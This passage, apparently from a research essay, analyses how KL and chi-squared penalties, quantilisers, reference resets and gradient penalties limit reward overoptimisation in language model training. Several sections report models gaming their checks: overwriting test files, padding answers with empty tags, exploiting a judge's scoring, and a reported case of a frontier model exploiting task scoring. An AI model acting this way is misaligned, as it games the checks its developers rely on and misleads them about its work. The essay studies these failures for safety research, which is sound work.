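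For best-of-n, the shortfall is at most of the order of C/n + √(n · ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors and taking rewards between 0 and 1. As n grows, the sample is more likely to contain an output as good as the target's, which shrinks the first term, but also more likely to contain one the proxy overrates, which increases the second. The best n balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall of order (C · ε²)^(1/3). Huang, Block and colleagues construct problems on which the shortfall does grow with √n, so a more careful proof could not remove the second term.

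A χ² penalty does better. If the penalty is β times half the χ² divergence, the best policy is

policy(y) = reference(y) · max(0, r(y) − λ) / β

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. An output's probability now grows in proportion to its proxy reward above a cutoff, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty lets one output gain on another by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A χ² penalty with the same β limits any output's gain over its reference probability to a factor of about 10. With a suitable β, the shortfall has order √(C · ε²), which matches the unavoidable minimum apart from a constant.

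The table compares these guarantees for a proxy with an error of 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Coverage coefficient | Distance of a single output (nats) | Best-of-n, best choice of n | χ² penalty, best choice of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, both guarantees allow a shortfall of 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so they rule nothing out. For a proxy that is usually accurate to within 1 per cent, they reach this point at about 9 nats. Cutting the error tenfold raises that limit by only 4.6 nats, and a useful guarantee at 139 nats would require an error below about 10⁻³⁰.

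These are worst-case results, and a particular reward may stay accurate far from the reference. A formal proof checker, for example, is no less reliable on proofs that are unlikely under the reference. If the checker never errs, ε is zero and overoptimisation can't occur, though best-of-n would still need roughly C samples to find a valid proof.

### What the χ² penalty achieves in practice

In the original three-answer example, the best χ² penalty raises the true reward to 0.64, compared with 0.144 for KL and 0.8 for a well-chosen quantiliser. The χ² policy gives the good answer 82 per cent of the time and the hack 18 per cent, because the hack's extra point only doubles its weight relative to the good answer. When the good answer is rarer, even the weakest optimisation for the proxy lowers the true reward, because a better divergence can exploit a positive covariance between the proxy and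 the true reward but cannot create one.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested a method that approximates the χ² solution by drawing samples and accepting some at random. On school mathematics problems, with their smallest reward model, picking the best of 8,192 answers (best-of-n) lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6 per cent, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With their largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the χ² method by 12.4 per cent. Many of the differences in their results were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the χ² method, because they chose the best β for it but kept n fixed.

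Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the same idea to training on a fixed set of human comparisons. They change one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of each probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. They construct a problem on which ordinary DPO's shortfall shrinks only as 1/log M for M comparisons, whatever the value of β, while their version's shrinks as 1/√M. Ignoring constants, a million comparisons would leave a shortfall of about 0.07 with ordinary DPO and 0.001 with their version. Adding an imitation loss to DPO, as Liu, Lu and colleagues proposed, fails on the same problem because the problem lacks the convexity that Liu, Lu and colleagues' theorem assumes.

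On a summarisation task, the two versions performed almost equally well at β = 0.05 after one pass through the data, with win rates of 56.5 and 55.8 per cent. At β = 0.005 after four passes, the χ² version still won 51.6 per cent of the time, while DPO won 0.5 per cent. The change therefore mattered most when the penalty was weak and training was long.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues guarantee that the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. As coverage of the desired behaviour worsens, the guarantee stops applying to that behaviour and holds only relative to policies closer to the reference. The trained policy is then guaranteed only to be not much worse than the reference, which is enough for a designer who just wants to limit harm but not for one who wants superhuman performance.

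Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, object that χ² regularisation can prevent a search from finding rare, excellent outputs. They adjust the penalty for each prompt, moving between KL and χ² according to how the proxy scores are distributed near the top. If very few outputs score near the maximum, they recommend selecting more aggressively. Their method outperformed fixed rules across their mathematics, reasoning and preference tests. But aggressive selection is risky when the few top scorers are mostly hacks, as in the example with the rarer good answer, and a developer cannot use the distribution of proxy scores to tell whether they are. Hsu and colleagues also state that selection works only if the reference already gives good outputs a non-negligible probability.

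### Asking for something unlikely

One argument in AI safety forum discussions of quantilisers is that no constraint of this kind can work for ambitious tasks. An AI curing cancer is very unlikely, so a rule that permits only likely outcomes would forbid it. Restricting each step to moderately unusual actions doesn't avoid the problem, because the departures compound. Picking from the top 1 per cent of actions 100 times in a row produces a divergence of about 461 nats from the reference.

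The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies the argument to a language model that imitates people. A single sample is very unlikely to describe a plan for taking over the world and, for the same reason, very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Drawing many samples and keeping the best makes both more likely. The chosen text might imitate a brilliant biologist, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. The post concludes that any power a quantiliser adds to the underlying model comes with a matching loss of safety.

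A quantiliser's guarantee limits its expected harm to 1/q times the reference's. If the reference produces the desired output once in N samples, the quantiliser needs a q of about 2/N or less to produce it at least half the time. The limit on expected harm is then at least N/2 times the reference's. If N is 10⁶⁰, the guarantee is useful only if the reference's expected harm is extremely small.

However, the argument needs to show that harm is likely, and an upper limit above 100 per cent only means that harm is no longer ruled out. A commenter on the post replied that quantilisers suit tasks where the training distribution is safe and success needs little filtering. They thought the trade-off between filtering and safety mattered less than the danger that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with. But this reply gives no assurance of safety for tasks that need heavy filtering.

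### What a budget of 139 nats excludes

According to premise 4, a constraint loose enough to reach the useful behaviour no longer excludes the hacks. The arithmetic supports this for a single KL budget on the whole task. A budget of 139 nats lets a policy always produce any output that the reference gives at least once in about 10⁶⁰ samples. Always producing a one-in-a-trillion hack uses only 28 nats. A 20-token command, which is long enough to overwrite a test file, uses 138 nats if each token has a probability of one in a thousand. Under the same budget, even an event with a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ could happen about 60 per cent of the time.

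A fixed penalty weak enough to allow the desired behaviour can also allow a reward hack. Suppose an automatic check gives 1 point for passing, and a solution can pass either by making 200 correct decisions, each with probability 1/2 under the reference, or by a hack with a reference probability of one in a million. The honest solution becomes as likely as an ordinary failure only when the penalty coefficient β falls to 1/139, or about 0.007. The hack reaches that point at 1/13.8, or about 0.07, so in this example any β low enough to allow the honest solution also allows the hack. At β = 0.01, the policy hacks almost every time and solves the task honestly about once in 10⁵⁴ attempts.

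Suppose instead that the limit applies to each decision, so that no choice may become more than twice as likely as it is under the reference, given everything that came before. A policy can still make all 200 correct decisions every time, because each requires exactly a doubling of its probability. But a hack that has a one-in-a-million chance at each decision under the reference can rise to at most two in a million, or 0.04 per cent over the whole task. This is a counterexample to premise 4 as a general claim, since the constraint permits a behaviour 139 nats from the reference and excludes a hack only 14 nats away.

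The protection depends on the harmful step staying rare under the reference in every situation the policy can reach, and a policy can change its situation, as the silent teacher did. The limit also doesn't prevent a hack made up of 200 fairly ordinary choices. To rely on it, a designer would have to know that the dangerous hacks require at least one step that the reference would almost never take.

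### When hacks are rarer than good answers

The KL penalty also affects which rewarded outputs the policy is most likely to produce. *Wrong the Same Way* pointed out that, under the exact solution, a good answer and a hack with the same reward keep their reference odds. This holds however improbable both are under the reference. Suppose good answers have a total reference probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ and hacks 10⁻⁶³. A policy that always earns the reward is then about 138 nats from the reference, yet it hacks only one time in a thousand. A limit loose enough to allow that divergence would exclude almost nothing, but the reference still makes good answers much more likely than hacks. Premise 4 overlooks that a constraint can permit a hack without making it the most likely outcome.

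The same effect works against the designer when hacks are more common than honest solutions under the reference. In the automatic check example, suppose a hack has a reference probability of one in a million, and the honest solution needs a series of decisions that the reference gets right half the time. Harder tasks need more of these decisions, and each one halves the honest solution's probability while the hack's stays the same. If the honest solution needs 10 decisions, hacks make up 0.1 per cent of passing answers under the exact solution. At 20 decisions they make up about half, and at 30 they make up 99.9 per cent.

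This fits the train and arithmetic puzzles described earlier, where models cheated mostly on problems that were hard to solve honestly. An anchor should therefore help most where a hack takes as much skill as an honest solution. For example, a false proof that gets past a nearly perfect proof checker might need as many unlikely steps as a true one, while a file edit that disables the checker would need fewer.

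If the hack scores higher than the good answer, the good answer needs a larger advantage in reference probability. Let D be the log of how much likelier the ordinary answer is than the good one, and G the log of how much likelier the good answer is than the hack. For some β to make the good answer the likeliest of the three, it is necessary and sufficient that

(r(hack) − r(good)) / (r(good) − r(ordinary)) < G / D

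In other words, the good answer must earn more reward per nat than the hack adds per further nat. In the original example, the left side is 1 and the right side is log 9 / log 10, or 0.95, so the condition narrowly fails. After the hundredfold cut in the hack's probability, the right side is about 2.9, and with a suitable β the policy gives the good answer most of the time. For a good answer 139 nats away and a hack a thousand times rarer still, the right side is only 0.05, so the condition holds only if the hack outscores the good answer by less than 5 per cent of the good answer's lead over an ordinary one. Pass-or-fail rewards help here because a hack that passes scores no higher than a correct answer.

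These results describe the exact solution, which training may not reach. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training on automatic checks that make mistakes. Without a penalty, bad answers either disappear or replace all the good ones, depending on which side of a threshold the training falls. With any positive KL penalty, training settles at one stable mixture of good and bad answers, partly because the penalty pulls the share of bad answers towards the reference's. This stops bad answers from replacing all the good ones, but when good behaviour is rare under the reference, the penalty pulls mostly towards bad answers.

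*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason why training with a small β may not preserve the reference's odds. A language model can easily learn to produce one valid output every time by making each of its tokens nearly certain, but it may be unable to represent the exact solution, which spreads probability over all valid outputs in the reference's proportions. The paper predicts that, in that case, a weak penalty will lead training to concentrate on fewer and fewer valid outputs. If the check also accepts hacks, a run whose exact solution contains one hack in a thousand answers could end up producing no hacks or only hacks.

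## How far today's capable systems have moved from human behaviour

Developers seldom publish how far a trained model has moved from its reference policy, so most evidence on the third premise is indirect. Some comes from games, where researchers have compared systems trained on human play with systems trained without it. The rest comes from language models, which developers have increasingly trained without a KL penalty.

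### Games with and without human data

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. At first, commentators thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. AlphaGo contained a network trained to predict human moves, and this network gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000. A policy that always played it in that position would have a KL divergence of about 9.2 nats from the human model on that move alone.

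A limit on each decision, such as a rule that no move may become more than twice as likely as the human model makes it, would have let AlphaGo play move 37 at most once in every 5,000 visits to the position. But many mild disagreements with the human model can add up to a greater distance from it than one startling move, as in the earlier task of 200 decisions. The match also doesn't show how much strength AlphaGo would have lost without moves as rare as the 37th.

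AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned Go from the rules and from games against itself, without any human games. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted human moves better but played Go worse.

The play of Go programs is good evidence that the strongest behaviour can differ from human behaviour. It has little bearing on whether safety requires regularisation toward a reference policy, because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won, so a program that maximises wins is maximising what its designers want.

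Diplomacy gave a different result. In this board game, seven players move at the same time, and most need temporary allies to win. An agent that learns only by playing copies of itself can settle on conventions that human players don't share. Researchers at Meta therefore developed piKL, a search method that chooses each action with probability proportional to

human_model(action) · exp(value(action)/λ)

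This is the same reward-tilted reference as before, with λ in place of β. An action's value is the agent's estimate of how well the action will turn out, given what the other players are likely to do.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies a version of piKL to Diplomacy without negotiation. Two agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, and both had higher average scores than every human who played more than two games.

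The anchor helped here because the other players were people. It kept the agent's expectations of them realistic and its own moves within conventions they understood. The same reasoning suggests that good teaching or negotiation is closer to human behaviour than good Go is, since a lesson works only if the pupil can follow it. The third premise may therefore hold for only some kinds of capability.

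### Recipes that drop the penalty

For language models, developers' choices are suggestive but hard to interpret. *DAPO* removed the KL penalty because a reasoning model can move far from its starting point, but did not measure what the removal contributed. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 points with ordinary GRPO to 50 with the full method, but the paper's step-by-step breakdown of that gain does not include removing the penalty.

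The method still limits how quickly the policy changes. In each round, the policy generates a batch of answers, and the update stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has grown by a set factor, usually 1.2. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to only about 0.012 in one round. The team thought this discouraged exploration, so they raised the factor to 1.28.

The next round starts from the new probability, however, so these increases compound, and clipping of this kind slows the policy's movement but does not hold it near the reference. If a token gained the full factor every time, it would rise from 0.01 to one half in 22 rounds with the old limit and 16 with the new one. A token that starts at one in a million would reach one half in 72 and 54 rounds, respectively.

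Lambert reports that the penalty is also disappearing from the training of agents (models that use tools over many steps). He cites the GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax recipes.

The report *GLM-5* (2026) confirms that its developers removed the KL term in the reasoning stage of training "to accelerate RL improvement". *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Lambert, its recipe has neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, developed TMax, a recipe for training models to work in a computer's command line, which they describe in *TMAX*. The model's published settings, in Ai2's *tmax 9b*, list a KL weight of zero.

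GLM-5's developers kept other kinds of reference. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, they used human experts' answers to anchor style and quality, because optimising on model-written text alone tended to produce verbose and formulaic answers. They had evidently seen the model drift from human writing.

They also finished training by pulling the model back towards its own earlier checkpoints, to recover skills that later stages had eroded. For each token the model writes, this final stage uses as its training signal

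log [ teacher(token) / policy(token) ]

where the teacher is the final checkpoint of an earlier stage. The average of this quantity over the policy's own outputs is −KL(policy ‖ teacher), so training to raise it reduces the divergence from the teacher. The reasoning stage is therefore free to move away from its starting point, and a KL term later brings the model back towards the result of that stage. Human behaviour is no longer the reference, because the teachers have themselves been through reinforcement learning.

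Regularisation in these recipes mostly deals with numerical differences between the program that generates the model's text and the one that calculates the updates. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and in long tasks the text may also come from an older version of the model. *GLM-5* describes ignoring any token where one program's probability is more than twice the other's. TMax ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much by another measure. Both checks compare the policy with a near-copy of itself, so they would let it move any distance from human text as long as it moved gradually.

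Lambert, who worked on TMax, says a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out. Instability increased once the model took more than ten turns in a task, and was absent when it took fewer than five.

Ivison and colleagues often saw runs collapse after about 300 steps. They made training more stable by calculating the model's final layer at higher precision, sampling more attempts at each task, and improving the isolated environments in which the agent worked. With less noise from those environments, a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps could train smoothly to 1,000. At least part of the instability came from engineering faults that could be fixed directly, without lowering reward. The trade-off Lambert measured is a reason to prefer those fixes, but it does not show that useful command-line work requires moving far from the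 reference policy.

### Collapse and forgetting

Two studies of models that process images or video also support keeping a penalty. In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to reason about pictures. Without the penalty, it learned faster and scored higher on MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, for most of the run, but its score later began to fall while the penalised model's was still rising. The unpenalised model also did worse on general benchmarks and fluctuated more during training.

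They attribute the later decline to the model moving so far from its starting point that it forgot earlier knowledge. An unpenalised run that stopped early would have looked like the better choice on the reasoning benchmark alone.

Their remedy is to relax the penalty on correct answers to difficult problems. If d is the share of the model's attempts that fail, a correct answer incurs the usual penalty multiplied by

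1 − exp(e · (d − 1))

where e is about 2.718. When half the attempts fail, this factor is 0.74, and when 90 per cent fail it is 0.24. With this rule and a second one that discourages long wrong answers, the model's MathVista score rose from 57.8 to 66.2, and its score on MMStar, a general benchmark, rose from 54.1 to 61.3. The reasoning behind the rule agrees with the third premise on a small scale: a uniform penalty makes it hardest to learn the problems that the reference itself finds hard. Since the penalty on easier problems preserved general skills, Hong and colleagues did not have to choose a single distance for all behaviour.

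In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) taught models to answer questions about the size and position of objects in videos. Training collapsed easily without a KL penalty, and a penalty weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. They suggest that the nature of spatial reasoning problems may explain this result.

A weight that small can hardly keep the policy close to the reference. Their algorithm rescales rewards to a standard deviation of one, so the penalty for even a departure of 139 nats would be only 0.014 of a standard deviation. The penalty may instead matter when all the attempts at a question earn the same reward, because the reward then contributes nothing to the update and only the penalty affects the policy.

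Reward hacking occurred in the same project, which used that small penalty by default. In one version of the task, the model was supposed to write down its observations before answering, but it sometimes left them out. When Liao and colleagues added a reward for length, it padded some answers with extra empty tags. A penalty can therefore be strong enough to keep training stable but too weak to prevent reward hacking. A developer who reports that a small KL term "worked" may mean only that training stayed stable.

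### Why an unpenalised policy can stay close

Even without the penalty, reinforcement learning has some tendency to keep the policy near the starting model. The policy learns from its own outputs, so it mainly strengthens successes it already produces with some frequency.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 30 per cent of its attempts. A policy that always solves it can be as little as 1.2 nats from the model. Imitating a particular solution can move the policy much further without raising its success rate. If the model would write a textbook's solution only once in a billion attempts, a policy that always copies that solution is 20.7 nats from the model.

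*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) studies this tendency. According to Lambert's summary, it found that among policies that did equally well on a new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had moved less than those trained by imitation and had kept more of their earlier skills. A curve fitted to the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The benefit came from training on the policy's own outputs. Training on failures as well as successes made no discernible difference.

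The study measures KL(starting model ‖ policy), the reverse of the usual penalty. This direction tracks forgetting well because it averages over the starting model's behaviour. It is less useful for detecting hacking because, like the imitation loss, it barely depends on how rare a hack was in the starting model. An unpenalised policy could therefore keep nearly all its old skills and still have learned behaviour its designers never wanted.

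Lambert also shows a run with no penalty, in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained for about a million attempts. The KL divergence rose at first, then fluctuated without rising steadily while the reward continued to climb, a pattern he calls healthy.

Benchmark scores by themselves say little about distance. The earlier formula for raising the probability of a rare event also gives the smallest KL divergence that a rise in a model's success rate requires. Applied to average success rates over many tasks, it gives a minimum for the average divergence. The TMax results give these values:

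| Model and benchmark | Success before | Success after | Smallest possible average KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B model, Terminal-Bench Lite | 7.1% | 18.2% | 0.07 |
| 9B model, Terminal-Bench Lite | 49.4% | 65.6% | 0.05 |
| 9B model, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.5% | 29.6% | 0.02 |
| 9B model, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 72.2% | 93.3% | 0.14 |

The actual divergences are almost certainly much larger, because training changes many things besides the success rate. For example, the 9B model's reasoning and commands grew longer during the first 150 steps. But none of these gains in success rate requires a large departure from the starting model. Even a rise from 1 to 50 per cent, similar to the improvement *DAPO* reports on AIME, requires a divergence of only 1.6 nats. A large gain is therefore weak evidence for the third premise unless somebody also measures how unlikely the new behaviour was under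 the starting model.

### Solutions outside the starting model's range

A better test would be whether the starting model could ever have produced the trained model's solutions. Researchers usually test for this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@k translates roughly into distance. If the starting model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a policy that always solves it need be only log 256, or 5.5 nats, away.

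In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with verifiable rewards to their starting models. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the starting models overtook them with many. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

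Training can make a policy much more reliable while removing some of its rarer successes. Suppose a starting model has a 1 per cent chance of solving any problem in a set on each attempt, while the trained model always solves nine tenths of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 90 per cent and the starting model about 1 per cent. Further attempts do not raise the trained model's score, and the starting model overtakes it at about 230 attempts per problem.

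Yue and colleagues also found that the starting models already gave quite high probability to the trained models' answers. This is closer to a measure of distance than pass@k is, and suggests that these trained models had not moved far. *Adaptive Guidance* reached a similar conclusion about what reinforcement learning adds.

*ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, reports contrary evidence. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, with a KL penalty and occasional resets of the reference policy. The trained model regularly solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. In areas where it was already strong, pass@k at large k sometimes stayed flat or fell.

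The two findings are compatible if short training mainly sharpens existing skills and long, varied training can combine them into new ones. But no finite number of failures proves that a solution has zero probability. A starting model that fails 1,000 times may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts, in which case a policy that succeeds reliably could have a KL divergence of only 9.2 nats from it. *ProRL* therefore shows that reinforcement learning can reach behaviour that ordinary sampling rarely finds, but not that the starting model could never produce it.

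Pass@k can also overstate the starting model's ability. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would solve about 64 per cent of them within 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead on AIME at large numbers of attempts.

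The recipes limit how far training can move a policy at once. *DAPO* discards any problem on which the current policy's sampled attempts all succeed or all fail, because equal rewards provide no learning signal. Ivison and colleagues do the same with groups of 32 attempts, and about 40 per cent of their groups earned no reward. If the policy succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, a group of 32 has a 28 per cent chance of containing a success. That chance falls to 3 per cent if the policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and to 0.003 per cent if it succeeds once in a million.

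In a single round, the model therefore learns mostly from solutions within a few nats of its current policy. Success on one task can make another reachable in the next round, so these limits do not determine how far the model finally moves from its starting point. They explain why a short run would produce the pattern that Yue and colleagues found, and why *ProRL* needed a long run.

Work from 2026 has not settled whether training teaches new capabilities or makes rare ones reliable. Ivison and colleagues conclude that their training teaches new ones, because the 9B model also improved at mathematics and software repair, which they had not trained it on. But they ran each evaluation only three times, which is too few to tell the two apart. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, discussed in the previous section, predicts that a model trained with a weak penalty will concentrate on fewer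 and fewer valid outputs. That would lower pass@k at large k even if some of the remaining solutions were new.

### New mathematics and the need for a checker

New mathematics looks like the strongest case for the third premise, since no human text contains the result. But the proof may still consist of familiar steps in an order nobody has tried. In a modest example of this kind of novelty, the TMax model learned to use the command line to help solve AIME geometry problems. Its starting model did not do this, although it could already write code and reason about geometry.

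In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published results on FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of open problems. A solved problem shows that a system found an argument that passed the check, but it does not show which kind of novelty the argument has. Measuring how far the argument lies from human mathematics would require scoring each of its steps under a model of human mathematical writing.

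If every step turned out to be fairly ordinary, a limit on the divergence at each decision could permit the proof, but it would block one that depended on a step like move 37. The total divergence could be the same in both cases, so a single KL figure for the whole proof would not distinguish them.

A system's distance from human behaviour is less of a concern when a reliable checker can verify its results, as the rules do in Go. Lambert gives this as the general reason the KL penalty now matters less, since verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models.

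The results of training can depend on how well the tests check solutions. Ivison and colleagues generated their own command-line tasks and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, review them. It judged that 76.4 per cent had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and that 10.9 per cent revealed the answer in the files the agent started with. The team then repaired or discarded the faulty tasks. A 9B model trained on the final set scored 65.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench Lite, compared with 59.8 per cent when trained on the unrepaired tasks. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 2.3 points, close to the margin of error. The team thinks the repairs helped by removing shortcuts.

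More capable systems can still exploit weak scoring. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the scoring of its tasks. This supports the first premise, that optimisation finds errors in rewards, for one of the more capable systems of the time. It is much weaker evidence about anchoring, because outsiders know little about how such models are trained. *DAPO* noted in 2025 that leading developers concealed key details of how they trained their reasoning models, and closed laboratories still mostly do not publish whether they use a KL penalty or how strong it is. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether such a model exploited the scoring despite a strong anchor or without one.

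## Updating the reference or correcting the reward instead

Even if useful behaviour lies further from any human-generated reference as systems improve, as the third premise claims, developers can update the reference. If they periodically replace it with the latest trusted policy, the policy only has to move a short distance in each round of training. Developers could also keep the reference fixed and either change what the constraint measures or correct the reward so that less depends on the constraint.

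### Resetting the reference

Nvidia's ProRL used resets to train a small reasoning model for much longer than usual. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), also from Nvidia, describes the procedure. Although the KL weight was only 0.0001, the team found that the KL term could dominate the training objective as the policy moved away from a fixed reference, which made the updates smaller. To reset, they copied a recent version of the policy into the reference and restarted the optimiser.

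They usually did this when scores on a validation set fell or stopped improving. The scores worsened towards the end of the first run, then improved again in the second, which had a new reference but otherwise the same setup. During the third run, the answers suddenly grew longer because the model repeated itself and failed to stop. The KL penalty had not prevented this, so the team changed the reward to penalise answers that did not end properly.

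A reset avoids premise 3 by giving up the human-generated reference. But the new reference was trained on the same reward that designers don't fully trust, so the method assumes that the new reference is as trustworthy as the one it replaces.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that in theory resets achieve nothing that a weaker penalty would not. The best policy in the first stage is proportional to reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The second stage starts from that policy and multiplies it by the same factor again. After k stages, the policy is proportional to

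reference(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β)

This is the solution for a single run with a penalty weight of β/k. The table shows this solution for the three-answer example, with β = 2 in every stage.

| Stage | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) | Hack | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 6% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 13% | 0.13 |
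| 4 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 26% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1.67 | 43% | −0.11 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 2.49 | 60% | −0.33 |

A developer who watched only the divergence from the current reference would see nothing unusual while the true reward collapsed. The divergences across the six stages sum to 0.35 nats, but the final policy is 2.49 nats from the original reference, because the KL divergence between the first and last policies in a chain can exceed the sum of the divergences between successive ones.

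### Why resets did better than a weaker penalty

Ackermann and colleagues also compared the two methods by training models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. One run used a fixed β of 0.06, and another used a β of 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps. After 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. The second run had completed six stages by then, so the exactly equivalent fixed β would be 0.05, but no fixed β they tried matched the resets.

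Resets raised a 1B Pythia model's win rate against the dataset's reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, higher than the 68.5 per cent a 2.8B model reached without them. Resets made almost no difference to the strongest model, a 1.5B version of Qwen2.5, which won about 82 per cent of the time with or without them.

This complicates the early-stopping interpretation of the KL penalty. Real training only approximates the exact solutions, so two runs can reach the same proxy reward but produce policies of different quality.

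Ackermann and colleagues explain the difference by what happens within each stage. At first the proxy reward rises quickly and the gradient is large. Once the reward levels off, further training shrinks the gradient. As the gradient shrank, the proxy reward became less sensitive to small random changes in the policy's parameters, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers, as judged by the gold model. On this account, a long stage lets the policy settle where the reward model is reliable, and the next stage's penalty keeps it nearby.

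Two further results fit this explanation. Gradually lowering β while keeping the original reference helped less than resetting the reference, even though β was set so that each stage had the same exact solution as with resets. Longer stages generally gave better results, although they required many more training steps. But the gradient, the sensitivity and the reward model's error all fell together, so these runs alone cannot show that smaller gradients caused the improvement.

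### Penalising steep gradients

To test this more directly, Ackermann and colleagues dropped the KL penalty and subtracted from the reward a multiple of the gradient's squared length. They estimated the effect of this term by moving the parameters slightly along the gradient, recalculating the gradient on the same answers and taking the difference between the two gradients. In one set of experiments, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

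The table shows win rates for two models trained to follow instructions, and accuracy for two trained on school mathematics with a small language model as judge.

| Regularisation | Instructions, 1.5B | Instructions, 3B | Mathematics, 0.5B | Mathematics, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
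| KL penalty with resets | 27.1% | 49.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient penalty | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

In the mathematics runs, the judge was given the correct answer, yet policies trained without a penalty still exploited it by adding unnecessary brackets and tags. The gradient penalty worked best in all four columns, though the comparison is less fair for mathematics, where the team used a single untuned KL weight. The team also repeated the instruction experiment for the 1.5B model with two other reward models. With the most accurate of the three, resets did slightly better than the gradient penalty, at 42.4 against 40.2 per cent.

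The theory behind the method starts from pairs of similar answers. If two nearly identical answers should have nearly equal true rewards but receive very different proxy rewards, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. Suppose such pairs make up a share P of the pairs the policy produces, their proxy rewards differ by more than K, and their true rewards differ by at most D, where D is smaller than K. The reward model's prediction loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

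2 · (σ(K) − σ(D))² · P

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference in reward into the probability of preferring one answer. With K = 2, D = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.013. Penalising the gradient steers training away from policies that produce many such pairs. The proof that it does so assumes continuous actions with bell-curve noise, which language models don't have.

Using a gradient penalty means rejecting premise 2, because the penalty can limit damage without limiting distance from the reference. The method relies on the proxy's errors being steep and the true reward being smooth, and neither has to hold. A reward model that overrates flattery might give high scores to a wide range of flattering answers, so that small changes to an answer would barely affect its score. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour such a flat region and even cause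 reward hacking, though they didn't observe this. Changing one digit can also make a correct mathematical answer wrong, so similar text doesn't guarantee a similar true reward.

Moya and colleagues' theorem applies here too, because a gradient penalty uses only the grader's verdicts. The penalty can work only where the smoothness assumption supplies the information missing from those verdicts.

### Safety bounds along a chain

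The results with resets concern average quality. Resets also raise the limit on how likely a rare accident can become. Suppose each stage is a quantiliser that keeps the top tenth of its reference's outputs, and the result becomes the next stage's reference. One stage can make an output at most ten times as likely. After two stages the limit is 100 times the original probability, and after six it is a million times.

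An accident that originally had a one-in-a-billion probability could then happen once in every thousand outputs, and a one-in-a-million accident could happen every time. If the proxy stays the same, the six stages keep exactly the same outputs as a single quantiliser with q set to one in a million, so moving in small steps adds no safety.

KL budgets give much less protection. The table follows an event with an original probability of one in a trillion.

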